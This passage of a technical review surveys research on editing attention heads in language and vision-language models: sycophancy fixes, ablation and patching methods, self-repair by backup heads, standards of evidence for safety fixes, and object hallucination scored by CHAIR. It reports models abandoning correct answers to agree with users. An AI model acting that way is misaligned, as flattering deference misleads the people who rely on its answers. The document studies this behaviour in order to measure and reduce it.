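An early test of this idea used models that answer questions about images. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, asked about topics such as colors, objects and sports. The user then pressed the model to change its answer, proposing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 94.6% of the false corrections and 98.6% of the true ones.

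The team first reduced sycophancy by training the model in two ways, and then compared attention before and after. From about the 16th of 32 layers onward, the trained versions attended more to the image than the original did. This suggested that raising attention to the image directly might have the same effect without training. Their edit changes the logit e of every image token to:

e′ = e + λ|e|

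With the λ of 0.9 that they used for LLaVA, a logit of 2 becomes 3.8 and a logit of −2 becomes −0.2. The table gives the results in percent:

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | First answers correct | False corrections accepted | True corrections accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| More image attention, layers 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| More image attention, layers 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 | −26.4 |
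| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 16.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | −3.7 |

Raising image attention in the higher layers cut sycophancy by about 30 points and slightly improved the first answers, but it also cut acceptance of true corrections by about 32 points. Li, Ji and colleagues concluded that too little attention to the image in those layers leads to sycophancy. If so, more attention to the image should have helped the model tell true corrections from false ones, but the last column shows that it became no better at this. The edit seems to have made the model less responsive to the user whether the user was right or wrong, as one would expect if the extra attention to the image was taken from the user's message.

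Some leniency is warranted because the true corrections concerned questions the model had already answered incorrectly. It may have misread those images, and more attention to them could have reinforced the misreading. Supervised fine-tuning made the model better at telling true corrections from false ones. It also raised attention to the image, but because it changed the model's parameters, the extra attention may have resulted from the improvement rather than caused it.

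The edit had a smaller effect on two other models, lowering InstructBLIP's acceptance of false corrections from 68.8% to 59.6% and BLIP-2's from 38.3% to 34.3%. All three models are now old, but anyone testing an attention fix for sycophancy should still measure responses to both true and false corrections, because a model that agrees less often could simply be rejecting more corrections, whether or not they are right.

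### Heads that attend to the user's objection

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for sycophancy in particular attention heads. They challenged each of Llama-2-13B's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model almost always said it had made a mistake, and it abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

To find the attention heads responsible for the apology, the researchers ran the model on a second version of the conversation, in which the user agreed with the answer instead of challenging it. They copied each head's output from that run into the original one and measured how much less likely an apology became. About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. At the last position before the reply, the 64 most influential heads put an average of 46% of their attention on the challenge, compared with 15% for other heads.

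This fits the idea that sycophancy comes from attending too much to the objection, but the team retrained the 64 heads, including the matrices that determine what content a head moves, rather than editing attention weights. They left the rest of the model unchanged. Afterward, the model kept 87% of its correct answers when challenged, up from 19%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the figure to 84% but lowered its score on grade-school math from 34% to 25%, while retraining only the 64 heads raised the math score slightly.

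Retraining a limited set of heads was clearly gentler than retraining everything, but it is less clear that the problem lay in these particular heads. When the team retrained 64 heads chosen at random, the model kept 74% of its correct answers on average over five attempts, about four-fifths of the improvement. Training can evidently teach a model to stick to its answers through many different heads.

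The retrained model also remained sycophantic in other situations. On survey questions where users first described their own views, it matched the user's opinion 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before. Retraining had mostly changed how the model responded to one kind of challenge and left any general disposition to agree in place.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, 2026) used the same kind of challenge on two newer, smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to predict whether the model would give up a correct answer. The heads with the most accurate classifiers concentrated their attention on the later part of the conversation, especially the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. Those with the least accurate classifiers spread their attention more evenly.

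However, the team measured this attention while the model was writing its apology and its second answer. The model had already started to agree with the user by then, so attention to the apology could hardly have caused it to apologize. Attention to the user's disagreement could have contributed, but this measurement can't separate that contribution from the effects of having started to agree.

The intervention was a form of activation steering. Genadi and colleagues added a vector to the outputs of the selected heads, pushing them away from the direction that the classifiers associated with sycophancy. These are the percentages of correct answers that each model gave up:

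| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt telling it to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random vector added to the heads' outputs | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Learned vector added to the heads' outputs | 34.4 | 25.0 |

The learned vector worked much better on Llama than on Gemma. Genadi and colleagues suggest that the vector reduces sycophancy by lowering attention to the user's disagreement. But it is added to a head's output after that head has computed its attention weights, so it can change attention only in later layers. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they call the attention patterns a "diagnostic correlation". Their experiment does not show whether lowering attention to the disagreement would have worked as well.

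### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated two stages that the earlier work had treated as one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B science questions with four options and kept those the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

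In one experiment, researchers copied the model's internal state at the last position, one layer at a time, from a run without an opinion in the prompt into a run with one. If the copied state restored the correct answer, the opinion must already have affected that layer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure on prompts with no opinion in which the correct answer had moved to a different letter.

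When only the letter had moved, copying made almost no difference before layer 17, which indicates that the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onward. When the user had stated an opinion, copying began to make a difference at around layer 12. So the user's opinion enters the state at the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases what it retrieves.

The late heads that take information from the wrong option also retrieve correct answers when the prompt contains no opinion. Their misplaced attention is an intermediate step, much like that of the answer-selecting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Here, however, the upstream cause also involves attention, because a separate group of early heads brings the opinion to the last position. Ablating a few of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions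 without an opinion. Mistral and Gemma models of similar size spread the opinion signal over more heads.

This is probably the best case for treating sycophancy as a routing failure. An attention edit that stopped the early heads from drawing on the user's opinion would act close to where the sycophancy starts. An edit to the late heads would have to identify the correct option, as with harm pressure. But Chen, Ying and colleagues replaced or removed whole head outputs rather than editing attention weights. All the user opinions in their prompts were also wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the model would still take a correct opinion into account.

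The early heads generalized well to other ways of stating an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original test when the questions had no lettered options, when the conversation had two turns, and when the user described the answer without naming it. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the top ten were the same. Several of the others carried the original correct answer and apparently suppressed it, so increasing attention to the model's first answer might strengthen the suppression.

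Sycophancy may vary in its internal causes even when the replies look alike. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put Gemma-2-9B through 948 social situations with system prompts that made it agree out of warmth, to flatter or to avoid conflict. A judge that saw only the replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, but a simple classifier of the internal states was perfect from layer 14 onward. (It still reached 96.7% when the situation alone, without a system prompt, was meant to produce the type of agreement.)

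The three types of agreement relied mostly on the same attention heads. Only agreement out of warmth had specialized heads, and ablating the most important of these together had less than 5% of the effect of disrupting the whole layer. An attention edit that suppresses one type of agreement may therefore have little effect on another, and heads with several functions make a precise edit even harder.

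### Control over content and control over dispositions

The best evidence that attention can determine what a model talks about comes from *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), a paper from David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. Gandikota and Bau gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each of the model's 1,152 attention heads by how much it attended to the panel being asked about, and selected the top 100.

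They then asked what was happening in the comic without naming a panel. In the selected heads, they moved all the attention within the image to one panel and left attention to the text alone. Another language model read each answer and picked the panel that it fitted best:

| Heads redirected | Answers that matched the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 5 gaze heads | 36% |
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 other heads, chosen at random | 14.6% |
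| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7%. Redirecting every head made the output incoherent, so the result depends on choosing the right heads. When Gandikota and Bau changed the chosen panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing, its descriptions switched to the new panel. The method also worked on ordinary photographs. The model named the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads.

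The effect is much weaker in some models. Gaze heads steered Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models to the right panel in 63% to 83% of cases, but the best results for two LLaVA models were 35% and 39%, and Bunny-3B reached only 8%. The models that responded poorly all had image encoders that their developers kept frozen while training the rest of the system. Gandikota and Bau suggest this as a possible explanation but have not tested it directly.

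These experiments changed which content the model described, but not how it tends to act on that content, such as whether it contradicts a mistaken user or admits uncertainty. Even in the comics, when the target moved between panels in a scrambled order, the model described the new panels but kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3. A sycophantic model could attend to the right part of a photograph and still agree with a user who misdescribed it.

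A model that attends to an instruction won't necessarily follow it, either. In tests of automatic grading in *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found that more attention to a protective instruction did not reliably mean more protection.

Heads other than the gaze heads select the region that the model describes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used strips in which every panel held a shape and a letter, with questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" It found that a group of heads in layers 15 to 21 matches the word "star" to a panel and produces a pointer to that panel's location. Other heads carry this pointer to the position where the answer begins, and the gaze heads use it to read the letter.

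The team tested this order by copying the matching heads' outputs from a run where the answer was in a different panel. The model then gave the letter at the copied location in 85.9% of cases. But when they also held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the copied pointer had almost no effect, and the model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. The pointer therefore affected the answer through the gaze heads' attention.

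If the matching heads select the wrong panel, the gaze heads will attend to that panel, and a heatmap will make the gaze heads look like the source of the error. Redirecting the gaze heads could still correct the answer if the operator knows which panel is right. If the operator doesn't know, repairing the matching would be more useful.

Editing an intermediate step is also less reliable when information can take another path. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked all attention from the gaze heads to the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the name of the shape and the start of the answer. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when they blocked both paths.

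## What removing attention heads proves about cause

Researchers often choose which attention heads to edit by ablating them. They remove a head's contribution, and if the unwanted behavior weakens, they treat the head as one of its causes. Ablation gives better evidence than a heatmap because it changes the model instead of only observing it. But the result depends on whether other parts of the model can do the same job. In the comic-strip experiments, for example, the model usually still named the right letter after Gandikota and colleagues stopped the gaze heads from reading the image.

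In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads one at a time from a trained English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of those improved it. Most layers worked about as well with their single best head as with all 16.

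Still, the models needed many of their heads. When Michel and colleagues removed heads across the whole model, starting with the least important, the translation model could lose about 20% of them before quality fell noticeably. BERT, an early model for language understanding, could lose about 40%. Removing more made performance drop sharply. In the translation model, the layer that connects the French output to the English input needed several heads. Keeping only its best head lowered the translation score by 13.6 points, from a starting score of 36.

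Many heads that made no difference when removed alone did matter when removed together. Removing one head measures what the model loses while every other head is still in place, which can be much less than what the head normally contributes.

### Ways to remove a head

There are several kinds of ablation, and they can give different answers. Take the earlier example of a head with attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 10. Suppose that its average output over many prompts is 1.80 and that its output on one unrelated prompt is 3.00:

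| Intervention | What changes | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.05 |
| Zero ablation | Zero replaces the output | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average output replaces it | 1.80 |
| Resample ablation | The output from another prompt replaces it | 3.00 |
| Uniform attention | All three tokens get equal weight | 4.33 |
| Attention blocking | The third token gets no weight | 1.27 |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant, so setting it to zero can cause damage unrelated to the head's task. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled.

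Mean ablation removes only what varies between prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. If every prompt in the average contains an injected command, the average output may still carry the information that a command is present. Resample ablation uses a real output from the head instead of an average, but that output brings in content from an unrelated prompt. The results are noisy unless researchers repeat it with many prompts.

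The methods in the last two rows of the table change the attention weights but not the values, so they are the closest to attention steering. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses uniform attention to remove a head's preference for some tokens over others. The head still moves content, and in this example its output more than doubles. Attention blocking is a narrower test of whether the head needs to draw on a particular token or span.

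Comparing these tests can show whether attention is the right thing to edit. If zeroing a head stops a behavior but making the head attend uniformly does not, the behavior probably depends on something the head writes wherever it attends, so steering its attention is unlikely to help.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a component's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, that output carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching does not detect components that handle only the language or the request for a location, while zero ablation would flag them too.

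Patching can go in either direction, and the two directions answer different questions. Copying a state from a run where the behavior is absent into a run where it is present tests whether the original state was necessary. The reverse tests whether the state is sufficient to bring the behavior back. Suppose that a behavior depends on two components, A and B:

| How A and B work together | Corrupt A in a normal run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
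|---|---|---|
| The behavior needs both | Behavior stops | No effect |
| Either one is enough | No effect | Behavior returns |

Ablation reliably finds components that depend on one another but misses those that have a substitute. Patching scores can also mislead when components interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that a component's patching score includes how much its effect depends on the state of other components. In a well-studied part of GPT-2, heads that matter only under certain conditions looked either irrelevant or more important than they were.

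### How backup heads take over

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the part of GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, that picks the right name to finish a sentence. If the text says that Mary and John visited a store and then continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this information to turn attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The model prefers the correct name in 99.3% of such sentences.

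Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to remove all three name movers at once. The model's margin (the score of the correct name minus the score of the other) fell by only 5%. The model should have failed if only these heads could copy the name, but other heads had started to copy it. They called the eight most influential of those heads backup name movers.

Nobody could have identified all the backup heads by their normal behavior. Four closely resembled the name movers when the model was intact, but two copied both names equally and another favored the wrong one. The model also has heads that lower the probability of the correct name, so removing them makes the right answer more likely.

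Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as the general explanation.

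In one experiment, researchers ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score the correct token would otherwise have lost. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token and now lowered it less.

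Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through later components, with the loss after ablation:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

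If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than backup. Before a model converts its final state into scores, it divides that state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the correct token had a score of 15 and the divisor shrank by 2%, the score would rise by about 0.3, enough to account for all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

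Self-repair also varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model barely compensated, and sometimes it compensated so much that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Anecdotally, the heads that continue repeated sequences did not seem to benefit from self-repair. So no single correction factor can convert an ablation result into a head's true importance.

Ablation generally still reveals the most important heads despite self-repair, because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest. It is more likely to understate the importance of moderately important heads, so a small effect does not prove that a head is idle.

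### Finding the backups

By July 2026, researchers had a more systematic way to look for backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, first remove a known set of heads and then measure how much more the remaining heads matter:

growth = effect of removing a head after the known set is gone − effect of removing it while the set is present

Suppose removing a head has no effect at first but an effect of 1.0 once the main heads are gone. Its growth is 1.0, so it is probably a backup. A head with an effect of 0.8 in both cases matters, but its growth is 0 because it does not take over from the missing heads. An irrelevant head also has a growth of 0.

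In a further test of GPT-2's name-mover heads on a separate set of prompts, removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so adding up the results of one-at-a-time ablations would have missed almost half of the damage.

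Ranking heads by growth separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads, causing similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The ranking was therefore detecting what replaces the heads originally removed, not just a general response to damage.

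They also checked that the heads with the most growth were doing the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight heads that grew most at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. Growth was positively correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In tests on heads that continue repeated sequences in eight other models, heads chosen by growth did better than random heads in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. An operator could use the method to list possible backup heads, but it may miss some.

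Self-repair creates two problems for a safety fix. Researchers may leave out a head that contributes to an unwanted behavior because ablating it seems to have little effect. The behavior may also continue through other heads after the fix suppresses the main ones. For example, if the suppressed heads added 2.0 to the score of a flattering reply and later components restore 70% of that, the score falls by only 0.6. Self-repair happens within the same run of the model, so it needs no further training.

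These experiments replaced the outputs of heads or whole layers, so they don't show how much self-repair editing attention weights would cause. Some is likely, because later layers respond to a changed state regardless of what changed it. Other layers could also counteract a boost to a helpful head. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, feed-forward layers suppressed a token more strongly when the attention layers favored it more.

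### When the ablation itself is wrong

A large effect can be as misleading as a small one. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that some existing ablation code did not remove individual heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's result after the output matrix had mixed all the heads' contributions, instead of zeroing the head's own output before this mixing.

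Suppose a layer has two heads that produce 3 and 5, and its output matrix turns them into their sum and difference, (8, −2). Removing the first head correctly, by zeroing its output before the matrix is applied, gives (5, −5). Zeroing the first entry after the matrix is applied gives (0, −2), which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

Huang compared the two methods on GPT-2 small with a copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The mistake is easy to make because the faulty code runs normally and produces a plausible ranking.

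The choice of measurement can also hide effects. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying problems correctly and none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it can't show that an ablation made the arithmetic worse. On the copying task, an ablation could cut the probability of the right word from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing accuracy, since the word would still be the model's top choice. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model gave to the right answer.

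Safety tests often have the same problem. If a model refuses every request in a test set, ablating a head could make its refusals much easier to bypass without changing the refusal rate. A fixed set of attacks that all fail is no better at revealing which heads protect the model.

With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 copying problems and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, which corresponds to cutting the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of heads had as large an effect, so the result was not due to a lucky choice of heads.

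It was less clear that the heads were specific to copying. Ablating them also lowered the log probability of the right answer in arithmetic by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The gap between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but about 8% of those sets produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, the gap shrank, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.274). The heads still mattered for copying, but little evidence remained that they were specific to it.

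The heads may still have a special role in copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads passed the specificity test. Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task because the model can't do it, and Huang used only zero ablation. Still, a researcher who stopped after the first convincing result would have claimed more than the experiment supported.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

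Even a correct, specific ablation doesn't reveal what a head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four findings that researchers often combine into one claim:

| Finding | Test |
|---|---|
| The behavior needs the head | Ablate the head and see whether the behavior gets worse |
| The head's output contains information about the task | Train a simple classifier to read the task from the output |
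| The head's normal output can repair the damage | Restore that output in the same prompt after ablating the head |
| The head carries the computation itself | Copy its output into a prompt that asks for a different computation |

Quirke ran these tests on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The clearest example is adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B.

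Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct time by 1.875, equivalent to cutting its probability by about 85%. The largest effect on any other type of problem was 0.486, a cut of about 38%. The heads were therefore necessary for the time problems and fairly specific to them. A classifier could also usually identify the type of problem from the selected heads' outputs.

The most important of the five heads was in the first layer. After ablating it, Quirke restored its normal output at some positions and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Restoring it throughout the prompt repaired 82%, while restoring it only where the model gave its answer repaired 6%. The head evidently had its effect while the model was processing the question.

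Copying this head's output between problems does not support the earlier impression that the head selects addition or subtraction. Copying the output from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which is the direction expected if the head selects the operation. But the increase was 1.338 when the output came from a problem that required the same computation as the target. This control contained no instruction to switch operations and had a slightly larger effect, so the copied output must have disturbed the model's processing of the prompt in some more general way.

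Without the control, 1.209 would have looked like a success. A safety experiment could be misread in the same way. If copying a head's output from an honest answer makes a model more truthful, copying it from an equally well-written dishonest answer might work just as well. The head would then be affecting fluency or context, not honesty.

The head may be essential simply because it is in the first layer. Everything later in the model builds on that layer, so a head there can be essential without helping to choose the operation. Four of the five heads that Huang found were also in the first two layers, and McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large overall effects but almost no direct effect on the output. Early heads are therefore poor candidates for a targeted fix unless further tests show that they are specific to the behavior being fixed.

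None of the representative heads that Quirke tested for transfer carried a computation cleanly from one prompt to another. However, the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and it may miss some heads that do carry a computation. In one check, a vector already known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

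The transfer test matters when a safety fix relies on a claim about what a head represents, such as that it encodes whose instructions the model should follow, and has to work on prompts unlike those that led researchers to the head. An operator who only wants to weaken a behavior does not need the test, as long as the behavior depends on the head and the side effects are acceptable.

### What the same heads do in ordinary text

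Researchers usually find a head by using a narrow set of prompts, so they may see only one of its functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic built to show what a head attends to across a broad collection of text. They tried it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that Anthropic had already studied for particular tasks.

One early head was known for helping the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a long word to the first when the tokenizer splits a word such as "interpretability" in two, and it connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". An edit meant to change how the model breaks lines could therefore affect how it reads dates and long words.

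Even the description "connects the parts of a year" was not quite right. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples they had looked at gave no sign of that limit.

Another head selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. It is the kind of head whose attention shifted under harm pressure. None of the ordinary passages in which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to help the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text, such as a label in a classification task or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think these behaviors may all come from a single general function. Either way, editing the head to fix multiple-choice answers would risk changing the model's output on other kinds of text.

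A third head shows that a description can hold on test prompts and still explain little of what the head does elsewhere. Each of 185 invented sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was strongest on the foreign city. In ordinary text, many of the examples that activated the head most did not clearly fit this pattern.

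In one passage about a trip to Zambia, this head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. So the words in a span don't fully determine what information a head draws from it. Steering attention toward a safety rule also boosts whatever earlier heads have stored at the rule's tokens.

Checking a head's other functions has become much easier for users of open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. These pages are a good way to find likely side effects of an edit, but an operator still has to measure the edit's actual effects.

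### Evidence to require before a safety fix

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes typical evidence for such a fix. Basile and colleagues identified 32 heads associated with toxic language, and suppressing their outputs cut toxic text by 34% to 51% on several benchmarks. Suppressing random heads reduced it much less, which is good evidence that it mattered which heads were chosen. These results are weaker evidence that the heads cause toxicity in general, or that editing their attention weights would have the same effect.

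An operator could reasonably answer that a fix only has to work. For a filter that makes one kind of output less common, measuring the result on new prompts may be enough. A fix that protects against serious harm has to work on prompts that nobody has tested, and there it helps to know why it works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for agreement between several interventions, including patching that restores a behavior, ablation that removes it, and success on examples kept apart from the search. For heads that a safety fix depends on, a reasonable standard would be:

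1. The code removes the intended head and nothing else. A quick check is to confirm that the other heads in the layer have the same outputs as before.

2. The effect appears on new prompts and is clearly larger than for random heads from the same layers. The measurement should be one that can still move, such as the probability of a toxic reply, even when the rate of toxic replies is near zero.

3. Ablating the head weakens the behavior, and restoring its normal output brings the behavior back. If the fix depends on what the head represents, its output should also transfer to other prompts and do better than a matched control.

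4. The behavior stays weak after a search for backups. The operator should repeat the search with the fix switched on, because some backups become active only then.

5. The head's other functions can tolerate the edit. This requires tests on ordinary text and on unrelated tasks that the model can do well.

6. The actual attention edit works, at the strength the operator plans to use. Zeroing the output of a toxicity head removes everything it writes, while lowering its attention to an insult in the prompt sends that attention to other tokens. If the head produces toxic language whatever it attends to, the ablation will succeed and the attention edit will fail.

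## What attention edits damage: evidence from image-description errors

Image description is a good task for measuring the side effects of attention edits. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Many teams have tried to correct this error, called object hallucination, by editing attention. Some public image collections list the objects in each picture, so researchers can count both the absent objects that a caption mentions and the real ones that it leaves out.

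### The usual diagnosis and the usual edit

In most vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of tokens, and a language model continues the sequence with text. The usual explanation for errors in image descriptions is that the language model gives the image tokens too little attention and relies on what tends to appear in similar scenes. For example, after writing "kitchen" and "sink", it adds "oven" because kitchens usually have one, even when the picture doesn't show one.

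The usual edit raises attention to the image tokens while the model writes. PAI, a method from 2024, does this in every head, by an amount that depends on the original attention. Li, Ji and colleagues used a similar edit against sycophancy. Other methods edit only the middle and later layers, or scale down heads that seem to promote invented objects.

Part of the evidence for this diagnosis is that, on average, models attend more to the image when they name real objects than when they name invented ones. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, showed that this average is misleading. In LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 images, attention to the image fell as the caption went on, and invented objects tended to come later. At most positions in the caption, invented objects received as much image attention as real ones, or more. Some made-up numbers show how both patterns can hold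 at once:

| Objects | Image attention early in the caption | Image attention late in the caption | Share of mentions that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.10 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.088 |
| Invented | 0.11 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.062 |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the totals reverses within every group. Repetition also distorts the average, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than invented ones. The difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared when Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position.

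Attention in individual heads was still informative. A classifier that used each head's attention separately, along with confidence scores, position and repetition, distinguished real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.828 without the attention data. The paradox therefore weakens the case for raising image attention everywhere more than it weakens the case for editing a few well-chosen heads.

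### How saying less improves the score

The standard measure of object hallucination is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with the list for that image. It comes in two versions:

CHAIRi = invented object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a caption mentions a dog, a ball, a bench, a tree and a bicycle, but the picture has no bicycle. CHAIRi is 1/5, and the caption counts as a failure for CHAIRs. If the model had stopped after "ball", both scores would have been 0, but the caption would have been less useful. Mentioning the dog five more times would also lower CHAIRi, to 1/10.

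Researchers can also report recall (the share of the listed objects that a caption mentions) or F1 (which combines recall with accuracy) to guard against short captions, but neither measure detects repetition.

Ending captions early can improve CHAIR a lot because invented objects tend to come late. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tested the unedited LLaVA-1.5 with different limits on caption length. Lowering the limit from 128 tokens to 64 reduced CHAIRs from 0.512 to 0.280.

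### Fewer inventions in half the words

Sandhu and colleagues then tried to correct the heads responsible. They looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around invented objects, ablated the candidates one at a time, and selected the 32 that most affected the probability of the invented words. They trained a small adapter that changed the queries, keys and values only in those heads. They also added a penalty that lowered the scores of object words whenever the 32 heads together gave the image less than 8% of their attention.

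This is not a pure attention-weight intervention, since the adapter changes trained parameters and the penalty acts on the model's output. It is still a careful test of what happens when someone acts on the usual diagnosis. The results are for 400 images:

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.370 | 0.156 | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 0.310 | 0.141 | 62.1 |
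| Adapter only | 0.265 | 0.104 | 27.6 |
| Adapter and penalty | 0.230 | 0.096 | 29.6 |

With both the adapter and the penalty in use, object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The adapter shortened the captions. Its training favored human captions over the model's own longer ones, so the model learned to be brief as well as whatever it learned about objects. The penalty alone left captions at full length but helped less, and its effect on CHAIRi could have been chance (p = 0.21).

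The captions lost half their words but only about a tenth of their recall, so much of the missing text probably named no new objects. Someone who wants short, cautious captions might accept the lower recall.

To check whether brevity explained the improvement, Sandhu and colleagues gave both versions the same token limits:

| Token limit | Original: CHAIRs | Original: words | Adapter and penalty: CHAIRs | Adapter and penalty: words |
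|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.280 | 49.5 | 0.215 | 27.9 |
| 80 | 0.365 | 60.8 | 0.230 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 0.512 | 84.2 | 0.215 | 43.7 |

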